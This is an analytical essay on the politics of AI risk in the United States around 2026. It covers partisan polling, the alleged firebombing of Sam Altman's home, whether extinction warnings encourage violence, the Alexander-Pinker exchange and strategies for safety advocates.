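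The rise from 5 to about 25 points is harder to interpret because it compares two pollsters who offered different answer choices. The total hardly changed between their surveys and earlier ones. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. Sorting would produce a stable total and a widening gap, but confirming that it happened would require the same pollster to ask the same question repeatedly.

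### What the parties disagree about

Even in September the parties had much in common. Public First found that 17% of both Trump's voters and voters on the left thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 61% of Trump's voters and 72% of voters on the left. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Most supporters of both parties agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times.

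Two YouGov polls from the same week seem to contradict each other about the size of the split. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship", based on interviews with 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. The 24-point gap in the table comes from YouGov's poll for *The Economist*, whose interviews began on 18 September.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. "Very serious" measures intensity, and someone who thinks the risks are only somewhat serious may still want the government to restrict AI. Anthropic, which has a stake in the subject, similarly concluded from its own survey that Americans disagreed mainly in how strongly they held their views.

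Democrats and Republicans also differ in why they worry about AI and what they want done about it. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing their job or some hours because of AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. In the May Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. That disagreement probably has more to do with older attitudes to foreign policy than with AI, but it matters to anyone who wants an AI treaty.

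Majorities in both parties oppose local data centres, though the Democratic majority is larger. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac University poll in which 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans were against having one in their community.

Differences in how strongly voters feel still have political consequences. If legislators know that voters favour a rule only mildly and will not punish them for its defeat, they can safely side with a donor who opposes it.

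### Has AI become a major issue?

Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic-leaning polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people on 22–25 January 2026 and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more over the previous year than any other issue. The September poll that ranked it 22nd also covered 39 issues. If the two lists are the same, AI climbed seven places in eight months but remained in the lower half.

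How important voters say AI is depends on how the poll asks. Only 6% named AI in The Argument's poll, which let them pick just two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). When Pew Research Center let voters rate each topic separately, 44% called AI very important, which ranked it 11th of 16. That was slightly more than the 41% for environment and climate policy, which far fewer Republicans considered important.

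The partisan gap could widen just because voters care more about AI, since politicians gain more from taking a distinctive position on an issue that matters to voters. Blue Rose's research was partly meant to help politicians, and ITIF points out that the last slide of the firm's March report identifies which messages about AI increase support for Democrats. Any party may look for such messages, but Republicans who hear AI regulation presented mainly as a reason to vote Democratic get a cue to oppose it.

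Neither party had a clear lead on AI by autumn. A March poll for NBC News, which The Greek Courier (2026) reprinted, asked which party handled AI better. Republicans got 20% and Democrats 19%, less than either party got on any other issue in the poll. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on it, called AI "up for grabs". In April, Fox News (2026) found 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. AP-NORC found in September that few people saw an advantage for either party, although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

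### The 99 to 1 vote and the signals from Trump

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged or prevented states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort after a compromise with Ted Cruz, the provision's main supporter, failed. Cruz then voted to remove the provision too. The vote is the best evidence that Republican politicians don't automatically follow the industry.

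The count overstates how far the senators agreed, because supporters of the ban had little to gain from voting for it once they knew it would fail. Some who opposed it wanted to protect children or musicians, and others to defend the powers of the states. Few had to take a position on extinction. A lopsided count also predicts little about later agreement. Within about a decade of the 95 to 0 vote on climate treaties, the parties' supporters were more than 30 points apart on whether warming had begun.

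Trump revived the industry's proposal by executive order in December 2025, telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that this defied voters in both Republican and Democratic states. In a national survey in May 2025, more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. The order also gave Republicans who wanted state laws a reason to keep quiet, since pressing for them now meant opposing their own president.

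Trump's later positions were consistent with the order. He resisted calls for a slowdown because he thought China would gain, and in September he rejected Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. NPR reports that his advisers overwhelmingly favour faster development. The tech right amplified that position in the backlash after Coxon's resignation. The industry's super PAC spent money to support friendly candidates in both parties.

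Bannon offers Republicans a different cue. He accepts that China is a threat but rejects the idea that America must therefore race it. According to NPR, he asked the Pro-Human Assembly why Americans were letting Beijing set their pace, and wanted to cut China off from the technology instead. A Republican can favour a slower pace on those terms without seeming weak on China. Sanders could hardly give Republicans the same cover, since he wants a treaty with Beijing.

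Trump's voters were divided over pausing AI development in mid-September. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the Public First survey, reports that 44% of them favored a pause and 40% favored continuing. Nearly half also said that the United States should not give way to other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. Either some people must find both appeals attractive, or the party's supporters must be almost evenly split. In both cases, many of them would be open to persuasion by a leader they trust.

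### Did tone or cues move opinion?

Because of their timing, the polls cannot show whether a fiercer fight splits opinion on AI risk along party lines. Public First began its interviews five days after Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Trump had rejected new guardrails by the second day. Anyone who changed their mind that week could have been reacting to the accusation, to the president or to the Hugging Face attack.

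Comparisons between countries provide a little evidence. Public First put the same questions to over 2,000 people in each of six countries, and support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%. According to IRTAFAX, party differences were more visible in the United States than in Canada and the four European countries. Warnings about AI crossed borders easily, so their tone alone is unlikely to have produced a gap that was mainly American. Trump's cues are a better explanation. But Americans also saw more of the fighting, and they divide by party on many subjects on which people in other countries agree.

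The partisan gap also depends on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans and Democrats differed widely on the pace of AI, where Trump had clearly taken a side, but broadly agreed on human control, which hardly any politician opposes. Equal shares of both camps thought extinction almost certain. If hostile messages had made Republicans reject everything safety advocates say, fewer Republicans should have accepted the danger.

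Which party is in power may also affect how worried people are about AI. Republicans were the more concerned party while Joe Biden was president, and Democrats became equally concerned within six months of Trump's return. In CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure the proper use of AI, while Republicans were divided. Democrats could have become more alarmed without any escalation by safety advocates, either because they distrust the people now in charge of the technology or because they saw its richest investors supporting Trump.

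This evidence favours cues over tone as the explanation. Advocates may still bear some responsibility, because tone could have influenced the cues. If Ngo is right that their proposals helped to organise accelerationists, the campaign against effective altruism is partly a reaction to what advocates did. However, harsher messages in autumn 2026 cannot have caused Trump's order, which came nine months before that September's fight and served an aim that the industry already had.

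Advocates also send their own cues when they choose whom to attack and whom to give a platform. A Republican can agree with criticism of a company's conduct without siding against their own party, but not if the criticism treats the company's leaders as typical Trump supporters. A researcher could separate these effects by independently varying a message's tone and its target's party, and by also showing some readers Trump's position.

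### When division costs votes

Division doesn't always hurt a proposal. For example, in a hypothetical chamber with two parties of 50 members each, safety advocates could campaign quietly for a measure, or they could escalate, winning over one party while alienating the other.

| Measure | Campaign | Party A | Party B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Quiet | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Popular | Escalated | 48 | 10 | 58 |
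| Obscure | Quiet | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Obscure | Escalated | 45 | 7 | 52 |

The popular measure gains 18 votes in one party and loses 20 in the other, so it falls from 60 to 58 and fails if the chamber requires 60. The obscure measure gains 30 and loses 8, so it rises from 30 to 52 and wins a simple majority.

Much of the difference comes from how much support each measure started with. The popular one could gain at most 20 votes from Party A and lose up to 30 from Party B, while the obscure one could gain up to 35 and lose up to 15. If escalation put all of Party A in favour and all of Party B against, either measure would end with 50 votes. A complete party split would therefore reduce support for a measure that starts above 50 votes and increase it for one that starts below.

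The voting rule matters just as much. If a bill needs a simple majority, the popular measure would pass after either campaign, and escalation would only shrink its margin. If a bill needs 60 votes, the obscure measure would fail after either campaign, despite gaining 22 votes. Even a united party would need ten votes from the other side.

The example also combines two effects of escalation. Members who had never thought about the obscure measure may support it because they now know about it, while the losses come from making it a partisan issue. An event that drew attention to the measure without tying it to either party could bring the gains with fewer of the losses.

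AI policies fall at different points on this scale. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of American adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A partisan fight could badly hurt such a measure's chances, provided that legislators share their voters' views or fear losing their votes. A complete halt is less popular, with 30% in the same poll wanting companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Supporters of a halt have less to lose from a partisan fight, but publicity alone would not win them enough votes.

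Federal rules make partisan division a serious obstacle to passing laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and even after the Democratic victories of November 2026, any law still needed Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, so Republicans could still block legislation. In a state where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers, that party can pass a law alone, so a divisive campaign may do less damage there, at least until the other party wins and repeals the law. The treaty that Holly Elmore's group wants would need the support of two thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 vote, a party with 50 seats would need 17 votes from the other party to reach 67, even if its own members were unanimous.

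## Does talk of extinction encourage violence?

A divisive campaign may lose safety advocates votes in Congress. Their opponents also accuse them of provoking people to kill. They argue roughly that some people who hear warnings of extinction come to believe that a few companies will soon kill everyone, and that some of those people also decide that petitions, elections and lawsuits have failed. Attacking the companies can look like self-defence to someone who believes both things. The opponents conclude that a few people will therefore do it, and that whoever spread the belief shares the blame.

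Killing one AI executive would not stop his company, its rivals or the Chinese government from building AI. But attackers often reason badly, so talk of extinction could still prompt someone to try. The claim that those who warn of extinction would be to blame is more doubtful. If a newspaper truthfully exposes a fraud and a victim of it then assaults the culprit, few people would hold the reporter responsible.

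### The attack on Sam Altman

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to a gate. He then went to OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. The *Criminal Complaint* by FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) identifies him as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and alleges that he told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

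According to Villalobos, he was carrying a three-part document. The first part said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, advocated further killings, and named AI executives and investors. The second discussed "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman, if he lived, to treat his survival as a divine sign to redeem himself.

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists two federal charges against Moreno-Gama, with maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years. State prosecutors accused him of trying to murder Altman and a security guard, as Gold (2026) reported in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s house charged with attempted murder*. The US attorney said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Fox LA's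 *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* omitted that condition and reported that the authorities were already calling the attack domestic terrorism.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer had called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). After a hearing in July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, so no court had yet ruled on what he did or why. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports only that police were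 also looking for a woman they suspected of helping him, whose name they did not know.

He had little contact with safety groups. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act", but PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. He also joined the online forum of Stop AI, a more radical group, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it answered with a firm yes and that he then stopped posting. *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (RealClearMarkets, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that he had suggested "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs" elsewhere online. This referred to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

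If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, it is the best evidence for the accusation, because in it he gives extinction as his reason to kill. But it can't show that warnings turned a peaceful man violent. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi points out that nobody knows how much the talk on PauseAI's server influenced him and how much his existing views drew him there. Psychosis may also have led him to act, while his ideology determined whom he targeted.

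An earlier case involved a member of the movement, Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. According to Goldman, he had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI itself had alerted security staff at the major AI companies.

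People angry about AI can also turn violent without fearing extinction. Days before the attack on Altman, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. Gibson found a note saying "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) adds that Princeton researchers had counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres.

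### Who took the blame?

PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute all condemned the attack. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages work on AI risk, told The Washington Post that it was wrong to blame the safety community. But he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and he wanted continuous work to prevent radicalisation.

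Accelerationists were less forgiving. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite". According to the NonZero Newsletter, he singled out the title of Yudkowsky and Soares' book. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that such ideas "do have consequences". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so by Lehane's reasoning Altman had helped spread the idea that endangered him. Some commentators blamed Altman for stoking fear of displacement by AI, and others blamed critical journalists (Fortune, 2026).

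Altman was more careful than either man. SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026) quotes his blog post, in which he said he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives" and asked everyone to calm their rhetoric. He also said fear of AI was justified.

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* claimed that the movement's "followers" were now acting on its ideas. To claim more than one follower, it relied on a second incident two days later, in which police arrested two people after a gunshot near Altman's home. But according to Zvi, OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated to Altman.

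The people who cheered the attack were mostly outside the safety movement. Transformer describes Instagram users, many posting under their full names, asking where they could contribute to bail, much as others had made a hero of Mangione. They seem to have hated rich executives more than they feared superintelligence. Less talk of extinction might not have changed their reaction.

### Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*

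Three years earlier, opponents had accused Yudkowsky of promoting violence. In March 2023, a week after the letter calling for a six-month pause, he wrote in *Time* that six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and international agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he said, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

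That June, Andreessen wrote that the people warning of extinction were "already calling for physical violence". Others said that Yudkowsky wanted to bomb data centres, or accused him of advocating nuclear war. An airstrike is violent and might kill people, but Yudkowsky's essay proposed force by governments under an international agreement, and he did not invite anyone else to use it. He accepted a risk of nuclear war but did not propose starting one.

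A better objection for critics is that the essay's wording would permit an attack on a country that had never joined the agreement. That country would probably regard the attack as an act of war, so calling the strike law enforcement makes it sound safer than it is.

Zvi quotes a commenter who argued that anyone willing to accept such a strike has no principled reason to reject smaller acts of violence. But most people do distinguish state force from private violence. They accept that the police may imprison a thief, but not that his neighbours may lock him in a cellar. A desperate reader might ignore this distinction, but that risk applies to any argument for military force.

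### Research on violent and apocalyptic language

The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe published three experiments in 2014 on how violent metaphors affect support for political violence. He ran them before the 2010 US midterm elections, two with national samples and one with a local sample. Participants saw one of two versions of the same campaign advertisements, one with mildly violent metaphors such as "fighting" and the other with neutral wording. Kalmoe then measured their support for violence against political authorities. The metaphors increased that support among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults.

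This supports part of the accusation, because any message that reaches millions will reach some aggressive young people. But Kalmoe measured opinions, not crimes. The messages he tested are also closer to Haiku's advice that survival requires fighting than to the sentence "AI could kill everyone", which is frightening but doesn't describe politics as combat.

Surveys can exaggerate support for violence too. In 2022 Sean Westwood and colleagues reported four experiments with 4,904 people that used clearer questions and accounted for inattentive respondents. The median of earlier estimates of Americans' support for partisan violence was 18.5%, while theirs was 2.9%. Inattention had also made the links between this support and people's other characteristics look about four times as strong as they were.

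Nobody appears to have tested whether warnings of extinction, from AI or anything else, make people more willing to accept violence. Tech Policy Press argues from history that they might. The Islamic State used a vision of the end of days to suggest that ordinary morality no longer applied, and white supremacists who call themselves accelerationists (they want to hasten the collapse of society and have no connection with e/acc) have attacked people and infrastructure. But those movements also praised violence openly, so their crimes can't show what effect the apocalyptic belief had by itself, and many religious believers expect the world to end without hurting anyone.

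Transformer points to the climate movement, which has warned of catastrophe for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. This is reassuring, but climate change is slower than the disaster Yudkowsky predicts, and far more people share responsibility for it. Abortion may be a closer comparison. Millions of Americans believe that identifiable doctors kill children with the law's permission, and almost all of them are peaceful. Yet extremists have murdered 11 people in attacks on abortion providers since 1993.

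The pattern may be similar for AI. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, which implies more than 40 million Americans. If that belief eventually led to ten attacks, only about one believer in four million would have become violent. No survey experiment could detect an effect that small. The attacks would still harm people, and a campaign that doubled the number of believers might double the number of attackers.

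### Warning about a danger and denouncing a person

Zvi, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, says that advocates who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should say so, and may give a probability. But he thinks nobody on his side should call AI developers "murderers" or "evil", or say after an attack that the companies brought it on themselves, even if they think it accurate. He accepts the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because it describes cause and effect, but he objects to saying "Anyone who is trying to build it is a mass murderer".

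The risk of violence is a reason not to use the line that Haiku defended, "stop trying to murder our children, you sick freaks". It accuses its targets of something many people think deserves death, and it contains no more information about AI than a plain warning would. American anti-abortion campaigners went further in the 1990s by circulating "wanted" posters of individual doctors. Three of the doctors were murdered, and in 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that such posters could count as threats even though they didn't explicitly call for violence.

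The distinction reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Only a few companies are building the most advanced AI, and anyone can find out who runs them, so listeners can work out for themselves whom to blame. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and persistent critic of the safety movement, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious people "even without explicit calls for violence". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned in the same article against confusing groups that want to regulate technology with those that want to destroy it. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can also push some of them towards violence, as it did with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early 19th century.

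A warning may also be true even if some people respond to it with violence. If the danger is real, silence might prevent a few attacks while leaving everyone exposed to it. If it isn't, advocates should correct the warning, but deciding whether the danger is real takes evidence about AI. Shoshana Weissmann, whom Zvi quotes, wrote that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to the violence and had to stop, but she did not address whether the idea was true.

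Other opponents argue that people who really expected extinction would use force, so those who don't are either insincere or dangerous. When a journalist asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't attacking data centres, he said that doing so would not stop AI. Garry's List, a website hostile to the safety movement, quotes this reply and concludes that his restraint is merely strategic. Zvi answers that nearly everyone already agrees such violence is wrong, so advocates stress the less obvious point that it wouldn't work. He says he would condemn it even if it did. Advocates could avoid some of this criticism by always saying that violence is both wrong and ineffective.

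### Rules against violence

A movement can also forbid violence and expel people who favour it. PauseAI's rules prohibit violence, and Elmore told Goldman that the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages. She had earlier expelled Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter because they wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. The two founded Stop AI in 2024, and that group says it removed them both in 2025.

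Organisations have also enforced such limits on speech. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. On the EA Forum, the moderator brook announced a one-month ban for a user accused of promoting violence. A reader who had looked at the user's public comments thought the accusation was inaccurate, which shows that such a rule can be hard to apply fairly.

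A group's rules work best on people who want to remain members. Moreno-Gama went quiet after learning that Stop AI banned talk of violence, and Kirchner was free to start his own group after PauseAI expelled him. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent protest gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but nobody has measured how many would-be attackers such protest has diverted.

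### Accelerationists under the same test

Accelerationists also tell their followers that opponents are causing mass death. Andreessen's manifesto calls deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have averted them but was prevented from existing. A reader who believed this, and who thought a few campaigners were about to succeed, could reason his way to violence as Altman's attacker allegedly did. According to Clarke in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Verdon called the Plz Don't Kill Us residency "evil". By Zvi's standard, both men should change their language even if they sincerely believe what they say. If Krishnan is right that Yudkowsky's warnings helped to incite an attack, Andreessen would share the blame if one of his readers attacked a safety campaigner.

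No such attack seems to have happened, but there have been threats. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who is not a typical safety advocate, said that an investor had called for violence against him. After the attack on Altman, accelerationists taunted safety advocates as cowards for condemning it, and one asked Elmore why she didn't bomb a data centre. Saying that to someone you consider a fanatic puts other people's lives at risk.

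Claiming that opponents secretly favour violence may itself be dangerous. In 2022 Joseph Mernyk and colleagues reported studies of 4,741 Americans in which Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other side's support for violence by 245% to 442%. Participants' own support for violence fell by 34% after they learned the true figures. Nobody has repeated this with the two AI camps. But if the effect is the same there, accelerationists who insist that safety advocates want violence are making their own followers more willing to accept it, and safety advocates would do the same by treating a few threatening investors as typical of the other side.

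## What can advocates do instead of attacking?

Safety advocates who give up insults still have to persuade sceptics and get laws past wealthy opponents. They have tried several other methods, most of which also provoked some hostility.

### Arguing with opponents directly

In theory, a debate lets each side test the other's claims while an audience hears the best case for both. When Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell in Toronto in June 2023, the organisers polled the audience before and after. Opinion moved a few points towards LeCun and Mitchell, the sceptics, but nearly two thirds of the audience still thought AI threatened human existence. Safety advocates can lose support in a fair debate, though this one changed few minds.

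In February 2024 Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, debated Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. Leahy challenged Verdon's faith in markets and argued for regulation. Verdon replied that heavy legislation and central control are themselves dangerous, and that a society stays safe by adapting and keeping power balanced. Neither man appears to have changed his mind. Their disagreement depends largely on whether people would get a chance to adapt. Verdon's approach could work if the early mistakes with AI are small, but not if the first serious mistake kills everyone.

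Some people do report that conversations changed their views. Liron Shapira, a PauseAI member who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, argued in October 2023 with the researcher Quintin Pope, who thought that alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want, was basically solved. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Shapira writes that Pope "forced me to update my position", although Shapira remained very worried. The commentator Richard Hanania moved further towards scepticism, and in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* he credits conversations with the psychologist Steven Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson. He already knew both men, so personal access to sceptics may have mattered as much as their arguments.

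After the attack on Sam Altman in April 2026, Shapira also invited an openly hostile investor, Steven Balik, to talk. Balik had called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". By his own account in *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira passed an ideological Turing test, which means stating an opponent's view in terms the opponent accepts. The two men found some common ground, but Balik said he would keep using the insult if Yudkowsky was going to mention airstrikes.

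### The letters between Alexander and Pinker

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who had recommended patient argument in his essay on symmetric weapons, quarrelled publicly with Steven Pinker. Pinker, who had doubted extinction scenarios in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), is a sceptic rather than an accelerationist. Both men had joined email exchanges about language models in 2022. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson, a computer scientist who sided with Alexander, recalls that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities.

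On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on X, challenged him to a public debate. The stakes were $5,000 against $1,000, according to Shapira in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because he thought formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. In 2017 Alexander had himself listed the absence of a cheering crowd as a condition for a productive argument. In his reply to Pinker, Alexander conceded that live debates are bad for finding the truth and said he had wanted one so that he could read Pinker's words back to him and watch him squirm.

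Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can increase until a machine knows everything. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the letter, says he also thinks doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He does worry about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents, and wants careful engineering backed by independent oversight, legal liability and human control.

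Alexander answered in his own open letter that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, much as general intelligence links people's results on different mental tests. A cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person, yet a spoof paper he recalled claimed that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because every object is big in some ways and small in others.

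This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody can sensibly call one AI smarter than another, but it is weaker against Pinker's other points. A very intelligent AI might still need slow experiments to learn some things, though it could be dangerous without knowing everything. Intelligence alone also doesn't imply a wish for power.

Alexander's best evidence is his record. In 2022 he correctly predicted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple arithmetic, which Pinker doubted. According to IT之家, Pinker now admits that he underestimated language models. But he admitted this in his first letter, before Alexander replied, so the models' progress probably persuaded him more than the exchange did.

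The letters were partly courteous. Pinker apologised for any offence, praised Alexander's integrity and said he had attacked ideas, not people, though he stood by the word "preposterous". Alexander had accused him of saying, or sharing posts that said, that safety advocates fear AI only because they are male, and that nobody can trust them because they lead unconventional lives. If that is accurate, Pinker was helping to spread personal attacks, and the remark about men is the kind of psychological explanation that Ngo objected to in Kulveit's essay. But Alexander then called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". This moral denunciation makes his letter combative, even though it also contains a long refutation.

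Pinker (2026) replied at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He used Alexander's taunt, "Really? Really?", as a heading and quoted the passage from *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, where an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical verdict in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker calling Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points" and concern for machine suffering "depraved".

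Robbins thinks the men agree that AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned, yet by her own account Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fell short. She also complains that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" without learning what divides them. That may be true of people who only heard about the quarrel, but those who read the letters could at least compare each man's predictions with what happened, which they could not do with a charge about Alexander's lifestyle.

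### Asking for less

Advocates can also propose measures that give fewer people a reason to organise against them. Ngo suggested that a proposal should leave perhaps 20% of the scenarios its drafters fear uncovered, or leave 20% of the work to others, because covering the last part provokes disproportionate resistance. He thought that people who insist a plan must *ensure* safety are usually acting on a feeling of alarm rather than weighing costs and benefits. His main example was open-source AI, which he wanted advocates to leave alone unless it was their chief worry. He expected governments, the public and even AI companies to want regulation within a few years, unless the fight over open source made regulation toxic first.

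The case for partial measures can be written as

expected benefit = p × c

where p is the chance that a measure becomes law and c the share of the danger it would remove. Suppose a complete measure would remove all the danger but has a 10% chance of passing, while a partial one would remove 80% and has a 30% chance. Their expected benefits are 0.10 and 0.24, so the partial measure is much better, even if the danger is extinction.

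Opponents of this approach can reply that c is easy to overestimate, because a law that closes one of two routes to the same disaster may achieve very little. If developers respond to limits on large companies by moving to another country or building on open models, the partial measure might remove only 30% of the danger. Its expected benefit would then be 0.09, slightly less than the complete measure's.

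Open models could be such a route. One reader told Ngo that their largest supplier was Meta, not a small group of hackers, and that Meta's newest model rivalled the best closed ones. In early October 2026, Shapira's list of the week's news included an article by Anthropic about the spread of advanced cyber capabilities and about GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Ngo's advice depends on open models staying far enough behind the leading ones for governments to have time to deal with them later.

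After California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Scott Wiener, who had introduced it, returned with SB 53. The new bill dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and mainly required large companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The milder bill succeeded, though public concern had also grown in the meantime. The conflict continued, and within weeks David Sacks was accusing Anthropic, which had supported the bill, of regulatory capture. SB 53 also fell even further short than SB 1047 of what Soares thinks people who believe AI threatens extinction should demand.

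In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of brief posts, Ngo applied similar reasoning to campaigns for a pause. He accepted that public advocacy for strong measures can be valuable, but asked campaigners to look for ways to keep its benefits while reducing its downsides. He also thought many of them had given up on technical research too soon, because people have often underestimated how quickly science can solve a hard problem. A reader told him to disclose his conflict of interest more prominently.

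### Joining forces with ordinary people

Transformer's essay on the need for "normies" recommends almost the opposite of narrow proposals. Its writer visited a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. One sign read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke about Altman's dismissal that few passers-by would have understood. In a survey about two years earlier, 17 prominent safety experts had said the movement's biggest mistakes were being too theoretical and too insular.

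The essay's alternative is to organise around harms that people already notice. John Sherman, who runs the group GuardRail Now, told Transformer that his main concern is extinction but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". In the essay's hypothetical Ohio family, the father dislikes the AI rules at his office, a daughter wants to leave college for a construction job, and a data centre is going up behind the local school. Sherman wants advocates to work with all of them, and to recruit people who will talk to their own neighbours.

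Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for Humans First, argues that warnings about AI will never outweigh the industry's money unless large constituencies adopt them. He sees a few unaccountable investors and executives as the underlying cause of lost jobs, surveillance and data centres. Broad support would give the movement power over companies through customers, workers and voters. But blaming billionaires also brings back combative messages, because it invites moral denunciation as well as exposing interests, so a broader coalition isn't necessarily gentler.

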